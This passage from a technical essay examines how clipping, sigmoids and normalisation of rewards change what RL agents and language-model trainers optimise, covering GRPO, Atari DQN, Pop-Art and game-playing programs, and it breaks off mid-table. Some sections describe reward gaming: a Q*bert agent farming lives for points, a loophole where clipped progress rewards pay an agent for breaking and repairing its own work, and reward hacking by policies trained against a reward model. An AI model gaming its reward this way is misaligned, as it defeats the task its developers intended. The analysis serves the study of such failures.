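Azar and colleagues also note that maximising log-odds means maximising an Elo score. The Elo system, devised for chess, rates each player and assumes that the probability of winning is a sigmoid of the difference between two players' ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a different unit, chosen so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Raising the probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 382 points, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 takes 402. That seems reasonable for chess, since a player who loses one game in a thousand instead of one in a hundred has probably become much stronger, but a user who reads a single answer may get almost nothing from the equivalent improvement.

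The work they cite on Elo concerns a different problem. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players. The first beats each of the others slightly more often than not, and the second almost always beats the third. Elo can then rate the second player highest. For example, suppose the first player wins 60% of games against each opponent and the second wins 95% against the third. Ratings fitted to equal numbers of games between each pair give the second player a 56% chance of beating the first, when the true figure is 40%.

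Switching from log-odds to probabilities would not help here. Counting a game against oneself as even, the second player's average chance of winning is 0.62 and the first player's is 0.57, so IPO's reward also puts the second player on top. The error comes from squeezing a table of pairwise results into one number per player. (It may not even be an error, if the aim is to win the most games.)

A similar doubt applies to a four-action example from Azar and colleagues. With λ = 0.1, IPO favoured an action that lost to no other, whereas DPO favoured one that beat a single rival 99% of the time and lost to the other two. They attribute DPO's result to the 0.99 preference. But if all four actions serve equally as opponents, the unbeaten action also has the higher average log-odds (0.82 against 0.60), so the way log-odds stretch differences near 1 can't be the whole explanation.

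### How GRPO undoes a compression

After a function has been applied to the scores, a training algorithm can change their scale again. GRPO, for example, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly each response moves the policy.

The table follows four high scores through this step, with and without a sigmoid.

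| Stage | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Advantage from raw scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Sigmoid | 0.9933 | 0.9959 | 0.9975 | 0.9985 |
| Advantage from sigmoid scores | −1.53 | −0.20 | 0.62 | 1.11 |

The sigmoid shrinks the range from 1.5 to 0.005, and the division stretches it back to about its old width. A developer who chose the sigmoid so that high scores would hardly move the policy therefore still gets nearly full-sized updates. The only lasting change is in the spacing, with the gap between the lowest two scores now 2.7 times the gap between the highest two. Clipping at 5 would instead make all four scores equal and give no update. Fu and colleagues point out that a linear rescaling has no effect in GRPO, while a sigmoid still does.

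The division magnifies noise in the same way. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a group of eight answers in which seven tie and one scores slightly higher. That answer gets the same large advantage as the only correct answer in a group of eight would. If the slight difference comes from which people happened to give feedback, training reinforces it as strongly as it would reinforce correctness. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this, because a group with small differences then gets small advantages.

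### The critique of the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to dividing rewards by their standard deviation for a reason that applies even when rewards are only 0 or 1. If a model answers a question correctly with probability a, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(a(1 − a)). Dividing by it gives the question a weight of 1/√(a(1 − a)), which is 2 at a = 0.5 and about 10 at a = 0.01 or 0.99. They call this a question-level difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the mean but drops GRPO's divisions by the standard deviation and by response length.

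The weight is the slope of the function 2·arcsin(√a), where a is accuracy. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation therefore amounts to training on this function instead of on accuracy itself. Raising a question's accuracy from 1% to 5% is worth 0.25 on the new scale, while raising it from 50% to 60% is worth 0.20, so a gain of 4 percentage points outweighs a gain of 10. A gain from 95% to 99% is also worth 0.25. If every correct answer has the same value, this scale overvalues these smaller gains. A developer who particularly wants progress on nearly impossible questions might accept that, but the extra weight on nearly solved ones is harder to defend.

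Dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards, as GRPO does, doesn't make hard questions dominate training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a question's update is proportional to that standard deviation under GRPO, and to the variance under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Other things being equal, a question with 50% accuracy therefore gets about 5 times the update of one with 1% accuracy under GRPO, and about 25 times under Dr. GRPO. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), estimating advantages from groups that contain both right and wrong answers also introduces a bias, which the division rescales but does not remove.

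The experimental case against dividing by the standard deviation of rewards is weak for tasks with right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions and found that Dr. GRPO stopped responses from growing steadily longer, especially incorrect ones. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length, which explains that result more directly. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants on school mathematics with a one-billion-parameter model. The version without either division reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. The average gain was smaller than the gap between the two runs. Training lasted only 80 steps, and all variants were still changing when it ended.

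Forecasting gives a much clearer result, because the size of a reward difference carries information. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model samples two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If the event occurs, 0.9 scores better by 0.12. If it doesn't, 0.9 scores worse by 0.69. On average, the honest forecast of 0.8 scores better by 0.04. But with only two samples, dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse. The forecast of 0.9 gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of +0.6, so training favours it.

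*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derived this effect for larger groups and found that GRPO produced overconfident forecasts, while the same algorithm without the division produced calibrated ones. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, drops the division for this reason. It also proves that the division can make forecasts sharper, flatter or biased towards one outcome, depending on how widely the scores spread under each outcome, and that it is harmless only if the spread is the same under all of them.

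The division can also move the point at which training settles. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), a diversity bonus led the policy to keep using two different answers. With groups of four, the balance between them should have settled at 0.875 without the division. A numerical calculation predicted 0.686 with the division, and a trained nine-billion-parameter model reached 0.695.

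### Looking for the right scale

In forecasting, a scoring rule sets the penalty for each error, and for a mathematics test, the developer can decide to count every question equally. Both scales exist before training, so anyone can check whether a transformation departs from them. A score learned from people's choices has no such scale, and finding one requires an independent measure of quality.

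Fu and colleagues made one such check by comparing σ(r − r_ref), the predicted chance of beating the reference, with the win rate that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, gave the same policy. The two agreed well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a raw score 1.4 above the reference, and then the win rate dropped suddenly. Any positive slope above 0.8 was therefore too steep, because further gains in score went with losses in quality. The policies had been trained against the reward model, so the drop may reflect reward hacking more than how scores scale on ordinary responses. A win rate is also itself a preference probability. It can show that a score has stopped predicting choices, but not whether the step from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth as much as the step from 0.9 to 1.

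Data on how much people value improvements, such as the payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected, could show whether the raw scale or the sigmoid is right. One could take pairs of responses whose raw scores differ by one point at different heights, say 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, and ask people how much they would pay for each improvement. If the raw scale is right, the three amounts should be about equal. If the sigmoid is right, their ratio should be 0.231 to 0.072 to 0.011, so people would pay about twenty times as much for the first improvement as for the last.

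## Clipped step rewards in Atari agents and other sequential tasks

A game-playing agent collects many rewards in one episode, and its score is their sum. If a designer clips each reward before the agent adds them up, the agent learns to maximise a different sum. Even if clipping preserves the order of individual rewards, it can change which sequence of rewards has the higher total, just as it can change which gamble has the higher average. Games are convenient for measuring this effect because researchers can train an agent on clipped rewards and then evaluate it on the game's own score.

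### Counting rewards instead of adding them

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play seven Atari games from screen images. Their deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much discounted reward will follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, they replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. This limited the size of the errors the network learns from, which made it easier to use one learning rate for every game. They also warned that clipping could hurt performance, because it removes the difference between large and small rewards of the same sign.

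The 2015 version of DQN, as van Hasselt and colleagues describe it, clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1. This differs from the 2013 rule only for fractional rewards. For example, the 2013 rule changes a reward of 0.05 to 1, while the 2015 rule leaves it at 0.05. Atari games award whole points, so both rules give the same result there.

The 2015 version also clips the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the agent's current estimate and its learning target. Clipping the error can distort estimates even when rewards are left unclipped. Suppose an action earns 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. If the agent clips only the error, its estimate settles at about 0.11 instead of the true average of 10, because an upward correction of 1 in a tenth of cases balances a downward correction of 0.11 in the rest. If the agent also clips the reward to 1, the estimate settles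 at 0.1, which is the correct average of the clipped reward.

Ms. Pac-Man illustrates what an agent with clipped rewards maximises. A pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost is worth between 200 and 1,600 (DeepMind, 2018). Suppose the agent has time either to clear a corridor of 20 pellets or to eat 5 pellets and catch four ghosts worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points.

| Plan | Points | Clipped total |
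|---|---|---|
| 20 pellets | 200 | 20 |
| 5 pellets and 4 ghosts | 3,050 | 9 |

The second plan earns fifteen times as many points, but the clipped agent prefers the first because it scores more often. If every nonzero reward has a magnitude of at least 1, the clipped total is the number of gains minus the number of losses. Clipping has no effect in Pong because every reward is already +1 or −1.

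### Space Fortress

Psychologists developed the arcade game Space Fortress in the 1980s to study how people acquire skills. Agarwal, Hope and Sycara (2018), in *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress*, trained agents to play it with PPO. The player flies a ship around a fortress and fires missiles at it. Each hit raises the fortress's vulnerability by one point, but firing again within a quarter of a second resets it to zero. Once vulnerability reaches ten, a rapid double shot destroys the fortress instead of resetting its vulnerability.

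The game gives 100 points for destroying the fortress and deducts 100 for losing the ship and 2 for each missile. Agarwal and colleagues added 10 points for each hit, because an untrained agent almost never destroys a fortress and would otherwise have nothing to learn from. The different reward sizes made the critic's predictions swing and its gradients explode, so the researchers clipped the rewards. They then made two more changes, shown in the last column.

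| Event | Before clipping | Clipped | Final training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress destroyed | +100 | +1 | +3 |
| Fortress hit | +10 | +1 | +1 |
| Missile fired | −2 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Ship lost | −100 | −1 | −1 |

In the game Space Fortress, clipping made firing a missile as bad as losing the ship. It reduced the missile penalty from 2 to 1, and a hit earned 1, so even an accurate shot gained nothing. Agents trained with this penalty never destroyed a fortress. They averaged −5,470 of the game's real points in an easier version, where the ship turns to face the fortress automatically, and −5,700 in the full game. When Agarwal and colleagues cut the original penalty from 2 to 0.05 and changed nothing else, the averages rose to 2,732 and 993. Human players averaged 1,810 and −169 over their first 20 games.

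This repair can only have worked if the clipping rule left small penalties unchanged, as the 2015 rule does. Agarwal and colleagues describe their rule as setting all negative rewards to −1, but that would have turned −0.05 back into −1.

The clip also made destroying the fortress worth no more than a single hit. Agarwal and colleagues restored part of the difference by adding a bonus of 2 after clipping. Without the bonus, agents learned to fly, aim and fire slowly, but they did not discover the double shot and destroyed only 0.33 to 0.39 fortresses per game.

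Even the final rewards don't match the game's proportions. In the real scoring, the penalty for losing a ship equals that for 50 missiles, and a fortress makes up for one lost ship. In training, the figures are 20 missiles and three ships. The agents still played better than people, so this task seems to have depended more on ranking events correctly than on getting their ratios right. These comparisons show that clipping can erase a distinction the task depends on. But they are all between different clipped rewards, so they don't show that an agent trained on raw rewards would have done better.

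### Removing the clip with Pop-Art

Raw rewards cause trouble because of how errors travel through a network. Doubling the targets doubles the errors and also, in time, the weights in the last layer. The updates to the earlier layers depend on the product of the two, so they quadruple. Van Hasselt and colleagues designed Pop-Art to control the size of the targets without changing what the agent is trying to achieve. It works in three steps:

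1. Keep a running mean μ and standard deviation s of the targets.
2. Train the network's output n to match (target − μ)/s, and recover the actual value as μ + s·n.
3. Whenever μ and s change to μ′ and s′, change the last layer's weights to w·s/s′ and its bias to (s·b + μ − μ′)/s′, so that every recovered value stays the same.

For example, suppose μ is 10, s is 20 and the network's output for some action is 0.5, which means a value of 20. A very large reward then moves μ to 50 and s to 100. Without the third step, the same output would now mean 100. The third step changes the output to −0.3, which keeps the value at 20. The method also limits how much one extreme reward can disturb the network. If each new target has a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the running statistics, no normalised target can exceed 100 in size, whatever the reward. The agent chooses actions by the recovered values, so large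 and small rewards keep their true proportions.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Pop-Art with clipping on 57 Atari games, using Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. After 200 million frames of training, they tested the best agent for each game on 100 episodes with real scores. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%, so the typical game hardly changed while some improved greatly. Gopher and Centipede drew the most attention, and Frostbite went from below 50% to almost human level. Video Pinball and Star Gunner did substantially worse with Pop-Art.

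The clipped and Pop-Art agents also behaved differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent received the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet, whereas the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer approach scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99. Although the Pop-Art agent learned from the unclipped score, both agents gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

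Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found a different problem with unclipped scores in *Back to Basics*. They trained agents with evolution strategies, which try out many slightly altered copies of a network and move towards the copies with the highest total scores. In Q\*bert, where the player has to recolour every cube on a pyramid, one agent stopped finishing levels. Instead, it repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge, losing a life but earning enough points for a new one. Clipping would have made this trick earn no more reward than recolouring a single cube. But the agent was maximising the real score correctly, so the fault was in treating the score as the aim of the game.

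### Why clipped agents often score higher

The best argument for clipping is that agents trained on clipped rewards often earn higher real scores than agents trained without clipping. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on 57 games with an actor-critic agent, which trains a policy and a critic together, and averaged eight runs per game. Clipping again had a significantly higher median real score than Pop-Art. Agents trained on raw rewards without any rescaling did very badly, even though the optimiser adjusted its step sizes and clipped its gradients.

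Clipping makes rewards similar in size, and it also changes the objective. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) helps to separate these two effects. Its experiments trained a single agent on all 57 games at once, with and without clipping and with and without Pop-Art. The table gives the median score as a percentage of human performance.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
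|---|---|---|
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |
| Without Pop-Art | about 60% | close to 0% |

Clipping improves the result by about 60 percentage points without Pop-Art and by 9 with it. Most of the benefit therefore came from controlling the size of the rewards, which an agent can do without giving up the real objective. The remaining 9 points can't come from that alone, since Pop-Art was already controlling the scale whether or not rewards were clipped.

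Hessel and colleagues suggest that counting rewards is a good rule of thumb in many Atari games and may also make learning easier. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) similarly attributes the success of clipping to the way many of these games are designed. This is plausible because a player who scores often does well in a game that gives points steadily as the player advances, and frequent rewards give an agent more to learn from than a few large ones. On this account, clipping gives the agent the wrong objective, but the agent learns it better than it would learn the right one from unclipped rewards.

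This is a good argument for clipping in a game whose real score is available as a check. It's weaker elsewhere, because the benefit depends on frequent rewards going along with progress. It also concerns averages over games, and Pop-Art did much better than clipping on several of the games Hessel and colleagues tested, including Centipede, where the clipped agent was stuck with a poor policy.

Hessel and colleagues also tested their agents on 28 simulated control tasks. An agent with Pop-Art and other adaptive parts outperformed one with the usual Atari settings. This is weak evidence about the distortion from clipping, because every reward in those tasks already lay between 0 and 1, where clipping has no effect.

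Normalisation does not solve every problem of scale either. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested Pop-Art normalisation on the small task Catch, with 12 runs per setting. When all rewards were a thousand times larger, the agent scored 0.996 with Pop-Art and 0.002 without it. When all rewards were a thousand times smaller, both versions stayed near random play, at 0.005 and 0.008. At the original scale, the agent did slightly better without Pop-Art (0.993 against 0.975).

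### Compressing values instead of rewards

An agent can also keep the raw rewards and compress its estimates of their future sum, as Pohlen and colleagues did with h, their square-root function with a small linear term, εz. The network stores compressed values. To form a new target, the agent undoes the compression for the best action in the next state, discounts the result, adds the raw reward and compresses the sum:

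target = h(r + γ · h⁻¹(max Q(s′, a′))).

Suppose the next state has a true value of 1,000, the reward is 100 and γ is 0.99. The network stores the 1,000 as 40.6. The agent converts this back to 1,000, computes 100 + 990 = 1,090, and stores the result as 42.9. The agent therefore adds rewards at their full size, although the network handles only small numbers.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right values in two cases. In the first, h multiplies by a positive constant. In the second, h is any strictly increasing function and the task is deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. With no varying results to average, each compression exactly cancels the next expansion. The stored values converge to h of the true values, and the action with the highest stored value is the best one.

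Randomness breaks this cancellation, because the network then averages compressed targets. Take a sure 4 points against an even chance of 0 or 10. The sure option has a stored value of 1.28 and the gamble has 1.21, so the agent chooses the sure 4 over a gamble worth 5 on average. Expanding 1.21 again gives about 3.7 points, so that is what the agent believes the gamble to be worth. (The εz term makes h less cautious than a plain square root, and an agent using h would still prefer this gamble to a sure 3.)

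The repeated updates might also fail to converge in a random task. Convergence is guaranteed if the product of γ, the steepest slope of h and the steepest slope of its inverse is below 1. When ε is 0.01, these slopes are 0.51 and 100, so γ would have to be less than about 0.02, but agents normally use 0.99 or more. The case for using h therefore rests on experimental results and on the Atari emulator being deterministic unless experimenters add randomness.

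Even in a deterministic game, h can change what a network with limited capacity learns. *Return-based Scaling* notes that such transformations shrink large errors but not small ones, which shifts the emphasis of learning. The slope of h is 0.51 at a value of 0 and 0.026 at a value of 1,000, so a small error counts about 20 times as much near 0 as near 1,000. A network that can't fit every value will therefore fit those near 0 more closely.

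### Logarithms and separate bands

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) starts from a different problem. When future rewards are heavily discounted, the difference in value between a good and a bad action varies enormously from state to state. With γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1 at the end, wasting one step lowers the value by 0.059 when the reward is 5 steps away and by 0.0005 when it is 50 steps away. A network accurate enough to detect the first difference may be far too inaccurate to detect the second. On a logarithmic scale, the wasted step lowers the value by 0.105 in both cases, because it multiplies the original value by 0.9.

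Averaging logarithms would distort value estimates in random tasks even more than averaging square roots. Van Seijen and colleagues avoid this by splitting each update into two steps. The agent first converts its stored logarithm back to the ordinary scale and moves the result a small part of the way towards the new target. It then takes the logarithm of this new value and moves the stored logarithm towards it. A logarithm is almost a straight line over a very short distance, so as the first step shrinks, the averaging effectively happens on the ordinary scale. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values under standard assumptions, including in random tasks. Because negative numbers have no logarithm, the agent learns its gains and losses separately and subtracts the losses from the gains when it chooses an action.

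Another way to keep the objective is to split each reward by size. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* does this with an agent called Spectral DQN. In outline, with bands 1, 10 and 100 points wide, a reward of 50 fills the first two bands and takes up 39 points of the third. The agent learns from the fraction of each band that is filled, here 1, 1 and 0.39, and estimates a separate future total for each band. Multiplying these totals by 1, 10 and 100 and adding the results gives the value in points. Large rewards keep their full size, and the higher bands stay at zero until the agent finds large rewards, so those rewards don't overwhelm what it has learned from small ones.

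Spectral DQN suits games in which rewards grow as the player advances. It got much further than standard methods in two domains where rewards grow extremely fast. On six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat the other methods in three and lost to one of them in one game.

Later agents have mostly moved from clipping rewards to compressing predictions. MuZero, from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), uses h with a smaller ε for its Atari rewards and values. It averages on the compressed scale, so the caution about random tasks applies to it too. DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, which are close together near zero and exponentially further apart away from it. It then averages those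 values in their original units, so it gets the numerical benefit of a logarithm but still ranks gambles by their raw averages.

### When gains and losses no longer cancel

Clipping single steps can also reward an agent for going in circles. Language-model agents that carry out long tasks face this problem when their developers reward progress as well as final success. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each task into conditions, some of which depend on others. A second language model reads the agent's attempt and marks where each condition was met, broken or repaired. A formula turns these marks into a progress score between 0 and 1, and the reward for a step is the change in that score.

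Without a clip, these rewards cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. If progress falls by 0.8 and then recovers, the agent loses 0.8 and then regains it, so it gains nothing by undoing and redoing its work. But Chen and colleagues usually clipped the change in progress to between −0.3 and 0.3, to keep the step rewards comparable in size to the reward for finishing the task.

In one example, three conditions form a chain, and breaking and restoring the first earns a net +0.3. The table shows the calculation, starting with all three conditions met. While the first condition is broken, it counts for nothing, and the two that depend on it count for 0.37 and 0.14 of their usual weight.

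| Step | Progress after the step | Change | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first condition | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.3 |
| Undo the error | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.3 |
| Meet the condition again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.3 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.3 |

Clipping reduces one large loss, but the agent recovers it over two steps, each with a reward almost as large as the clipped loss or larger. If the agent undid the error and met the condition again in a single step, the clipped rewards would cancel. An agent could therefore gain reward by causing a large loss in one step and reversing it over several.

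Chen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in three training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In between 1.2% and 1.5% of 57,600 attempts, the agent broke a condition and then repaired it. On average, clipping lowered an attempt's total reward by 0.003 to 0.004, because it cut more from gains than from losses. It added more than 0.05 in at most 1% of attempts and removed more than 0.05 in about 3%. The share of attempts with a break and repair rose from under 1% to about 2% in the middle of training and then fell, so the agents do not seem to have found the loophole.

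This is reassuring for that task and model, but these agents had little opportunity to learn the trick because steps with negative rewards were rare. An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues on ALFWorld removed all penalties for lost progress, which is the same as clipping negative rewards at zero. Between the first and second halves of training, the number of rewarded steps per attempt doubled from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. The agent was probably earning some rewards more than once for the same progress.

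A more ordinary problem with the clip is that it undervalues large steps forward. If an action meets five of eight equally weighted conditions at once, progress rises by 0.625 but the agent receives only 0.3. Meeting the same conditions one at a time gives the full 0.625. This matters in WebShop, a simulated online shop where opening the right product can satisfy several requirements together. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 63.0% of tasks with the clip at 0.3 and 67.7% without an effective clip. A model with no progress rewards succeeded in 65.9%, so in this comparison the clip made progress rewards harmful instead of helpful. The differences may not be exact, because Chen and colleagues compared these settings on the same tasks they used to report the results.

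They also wrote a version that carries over to later steps whatever the clip removes. If the episode is long enough, the rewards again add up to the final progress score. This closes the loophole while still limiting each step's reward, but they did not use this version in any reported run.

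## Winning chance and winning margin in chess, Go and backgammon programs

A board game program can rate a position by how far ahead one side is or by how likely that side is to win. Chess programs usually measure a lead in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In Go, players score a point for every place on the board they occupy or surround, and the second player receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The margin is the difference between the two totals.

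Winning chance compresses the margin, because it rises with the lead but hardly moves once a game is nearly decided. The final result clips the margin, since a win by half a point in Go counts as much as a win by fifty. In Atari games, clipping led agents to maximise something other than the score that counted. Under the rules of chess and Go, however, only the result counts, so a program should arguably maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin.

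### Converting centipawns into winning chances

The chess website Lichess publishes a formula that turns evaluations by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, into winning chances. It is equivalent to

winning chance = σ(0.00368208 × centipawns).

| Lead in centipawns | Winning chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 100 | 59.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% |
| 500 | 86.3% |
| 800 | 95.0% |
| 900 | 96.5% |
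| 1,200 | 98.8% |

The first 100 centipawns add 9.1 percentage points, while the step from 800 to 900 adds 1.5. Lichess uses this scale to comment on people's games, because a loss in centipawns means little without the position it came from. A player who loses 300 centipawns from an equal position goes from a 50% chance of winning to 24.9%. A player who loses 300 from a lead of 1,200 goes from 98.8% to 96.5%. Lichess then converts the loss d, in percentage points, into an accuracy rating for the move:

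accuracy = 103.1668 · e^(−0.04354·d) − 3.1669.

The first mistake gets an accuracy of 31% and the second 90%.

In close positions, it makes little difference whether an advantage is measured in centipawns or winning chance. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, studied positions where the best move gives an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns, or roughly a 57–61% chance of winning by Lichess's formula. The curve relating winning chance to centipawns is still 95% as steep at 125 centipawns as at zero, but only 19% as steep at 800. A fixed tolerance in centipawns therefore allows a larger difference in winning chance when the position is close. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether language models give equivalent chess positions evaluations within 300 centipawns of each other. That allows a disagreement of 25 percentage points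 in winning chance between evaluations of 0 and 300 centipawns, but only about 2 points between 900 and 1,200.

The conversion also depends on who is playing. Lichess based its curve on games among players rated 2300. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post on the same site, compares that curve with grandmaster results from about 4,500 recent games. It counts only games between players less than 50 rating points apart, since a stronger player would score better from the same position. *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a question on the Lichess forum, contrasts the formula with Stockfish's documentation, where a one-pawn lead means a 50% chance of winning and almost a 50% chance of a draw. If a draw counts as half a win, that is an expected score of about 75%, compared with Lichess's 59%. Both figures can be right, because Stockfish's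 is for games it plays against itself, and people lose their leads more often.

### Minimax search uses only the order

Most chess programs choose moves by some form of minimax search. The program looks ahead several moves, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards from them, taking the highest available score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

A strictly increasing transformation f cannot change the move that this procedure selects. Since f keeps scores in order, max(f(a), f(b)) = f(max(a, b)), and the same is true of the minimum. A position that had the value v therefore has the value f(v) at every level of the search, and the best move remains the same. Beckert's *Einführung in die KI / KI für IM* illustrates this with two moves. The opponent can answer the first with an outcome of 1 or 2, and the second with 2 or 4. The program compares the minimums, 1 and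 2, and picks the second move. If the outcomes 1, 2 and 4 become 1, 20 and 400, the program compares 1 and 20 and still picks the second move.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta pruning, which gives the same answer as minimax but skips branches that cannot affect it. Converting its evaluations into winning chances would therefore not change a pure alpha-beta search. Real programs differ slightly because they also skip moves that fall short by more than a set number of centipawns, and those thresholds would need converting too.

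Clipping creates ties between moves in a minimax search. In *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead*, Maesumi (2020) trained a network on Stockfish evaluations capped at 5,000 centipawns in either direction, arguing that the size of an advantage beyond 50 pawns is "ultimately not important". The cap is reasonable for deciding who is winning, but it gives a forced checkmate the same score as a lead of 50 pawns.

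The choice of scale can also affect what the network learns, even if it makes no difference to minimax search. Maesumi divided the capped scores by 5,000 and trained the network to reduce its squared error. An error of ten pawns in a decided position therefore counted 100 times as much as an error of one pawn in an even position. Yet most positions in the data were within 250 centipawns of equality, a small part of the range. The final mean squared error was 0.017, and its square root is 0.13, or about 650 centipawns. Maesumi gives 85 centipawns because the conversion left out the square root. Training on winning chances would have put more weight on close positions.

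### Dice make the spacing matter

A backgammon program has to average over dice rolls, so the spacing of its scores matters. The standard example comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and Smaill (2008) also uses it in *Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence*. In this example, the program has two possible moves, and after either one the dice lead to one outcome with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1.

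| Move | Likely outcome | Unlikely outcome | Average | Relabelled outcomes | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 2.1 | 20 and 30 | 21 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 and 400 | 40.9 |

The relabelling keeps all four outcomes in order, but the second move now has the higher average. If the outcome depended on an opponent's choice instead of a dice roll, the first move would be better on both scales, because its worst outcome is higher (2 against 1, and 20 against 1). As with lotteries in general, only a change of unit or zero point is certain to preserve which move is preferred.

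Backgammon programs depend heavily on how well they evaluate positions because they cannot search far ahead. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, and a typical roll allows about 20 legal moves. One move followed by three more rolls and moves therefore gives about 1.5 billion sequences. According to Smaill, TD-Gammon reached roughly world-champion level with a search only two moves deep and a very good evaluation.

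The scale a backgammon program should use depends on the rules. A player who wins before the opponent has taken any pieces off the board scores a gammon, which counts double. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a cautious move wins 80% of games and never produces a gammon, while a bold move wins 45% of games without a gammon and another 25% with one. If every loss costs one point, the cautious move earns 0.60 points on average and the bold move earns 0.65. The bold move is therefore better when the players are playing for points. If the player needs only one more point to win a match, the extra point for a gammon is worthless and the cautious move is better.

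### Averages in Monte Carlo tree search

Go and chess have no dice, but programs that use Monte Carlo tree search, such as AlphaGo, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo, still take averages. They score each move by averaging the values of the positions they have examined that follow it.

Suppose that every position examined after move A has a lead of 3 points, while those after move B are equally split between a lead of 11 and a deficit of 1. B has the higher average margin (5 against 3), but if winning chance is the sigmoid of the margin, A has the higher average chance (0.95 against 0.63). If the opponent can force the bad outcome after B, a longer search will examine that outcome more and more often. B's average margin will then fall towards −1, and A will rank first by both measures. The two measures therefore disagree most when the search is short.

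Compression also weakens the influence that a move's value has on the search. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo, an open-source Go program, chooses the next move to explore. It picks the one with the highest

V + 1.1 · P · √N / (1 + n).

V is the move's average value, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that the neural network gave the move before the search began, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and n is the number of visits to this one. The second term favours moves that the network initially rated highly or that the search has rarely visited.

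Suppose there are two moves, and the network initially favours the worse one by 0.6 to 0.4. If the true winning chances are 60% and 50%, the better move gets about 900 of the first 1,000 visits. If they are 99.9% and 99.8%, it gets only about 410. Programs of this kind usually play the move with the most visits, so in the second case they would pick the worse move. Even if every evaluation were exact, the better move would not take the lead until the two moves had about 48,000 visits in total. A neural network can easily be wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, and then a longer search may not help.

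### Slack moves in won Go games

Go players call a move slack if it gives away points without losing the game. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) reports that professional analysis of AlphaGo's games found such moves in the endgame, and that AlphaGo often won by small margins. The paper attributes the problem to AlphaGo's reward, which depended only on whether it won or lost. Two moves that both guarantee a win therefore have the same value, even if one wins by more points.

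SAI's developers compared their program, which they had set to aim for points, with Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. On a small 9×9 board, each played 200 games as White against the same weaker opponent. Two strong amateurs then reviewed 20 of each program's wins without knowing which program had played.

| | Leela Zero | SAI |
|---|---|---|
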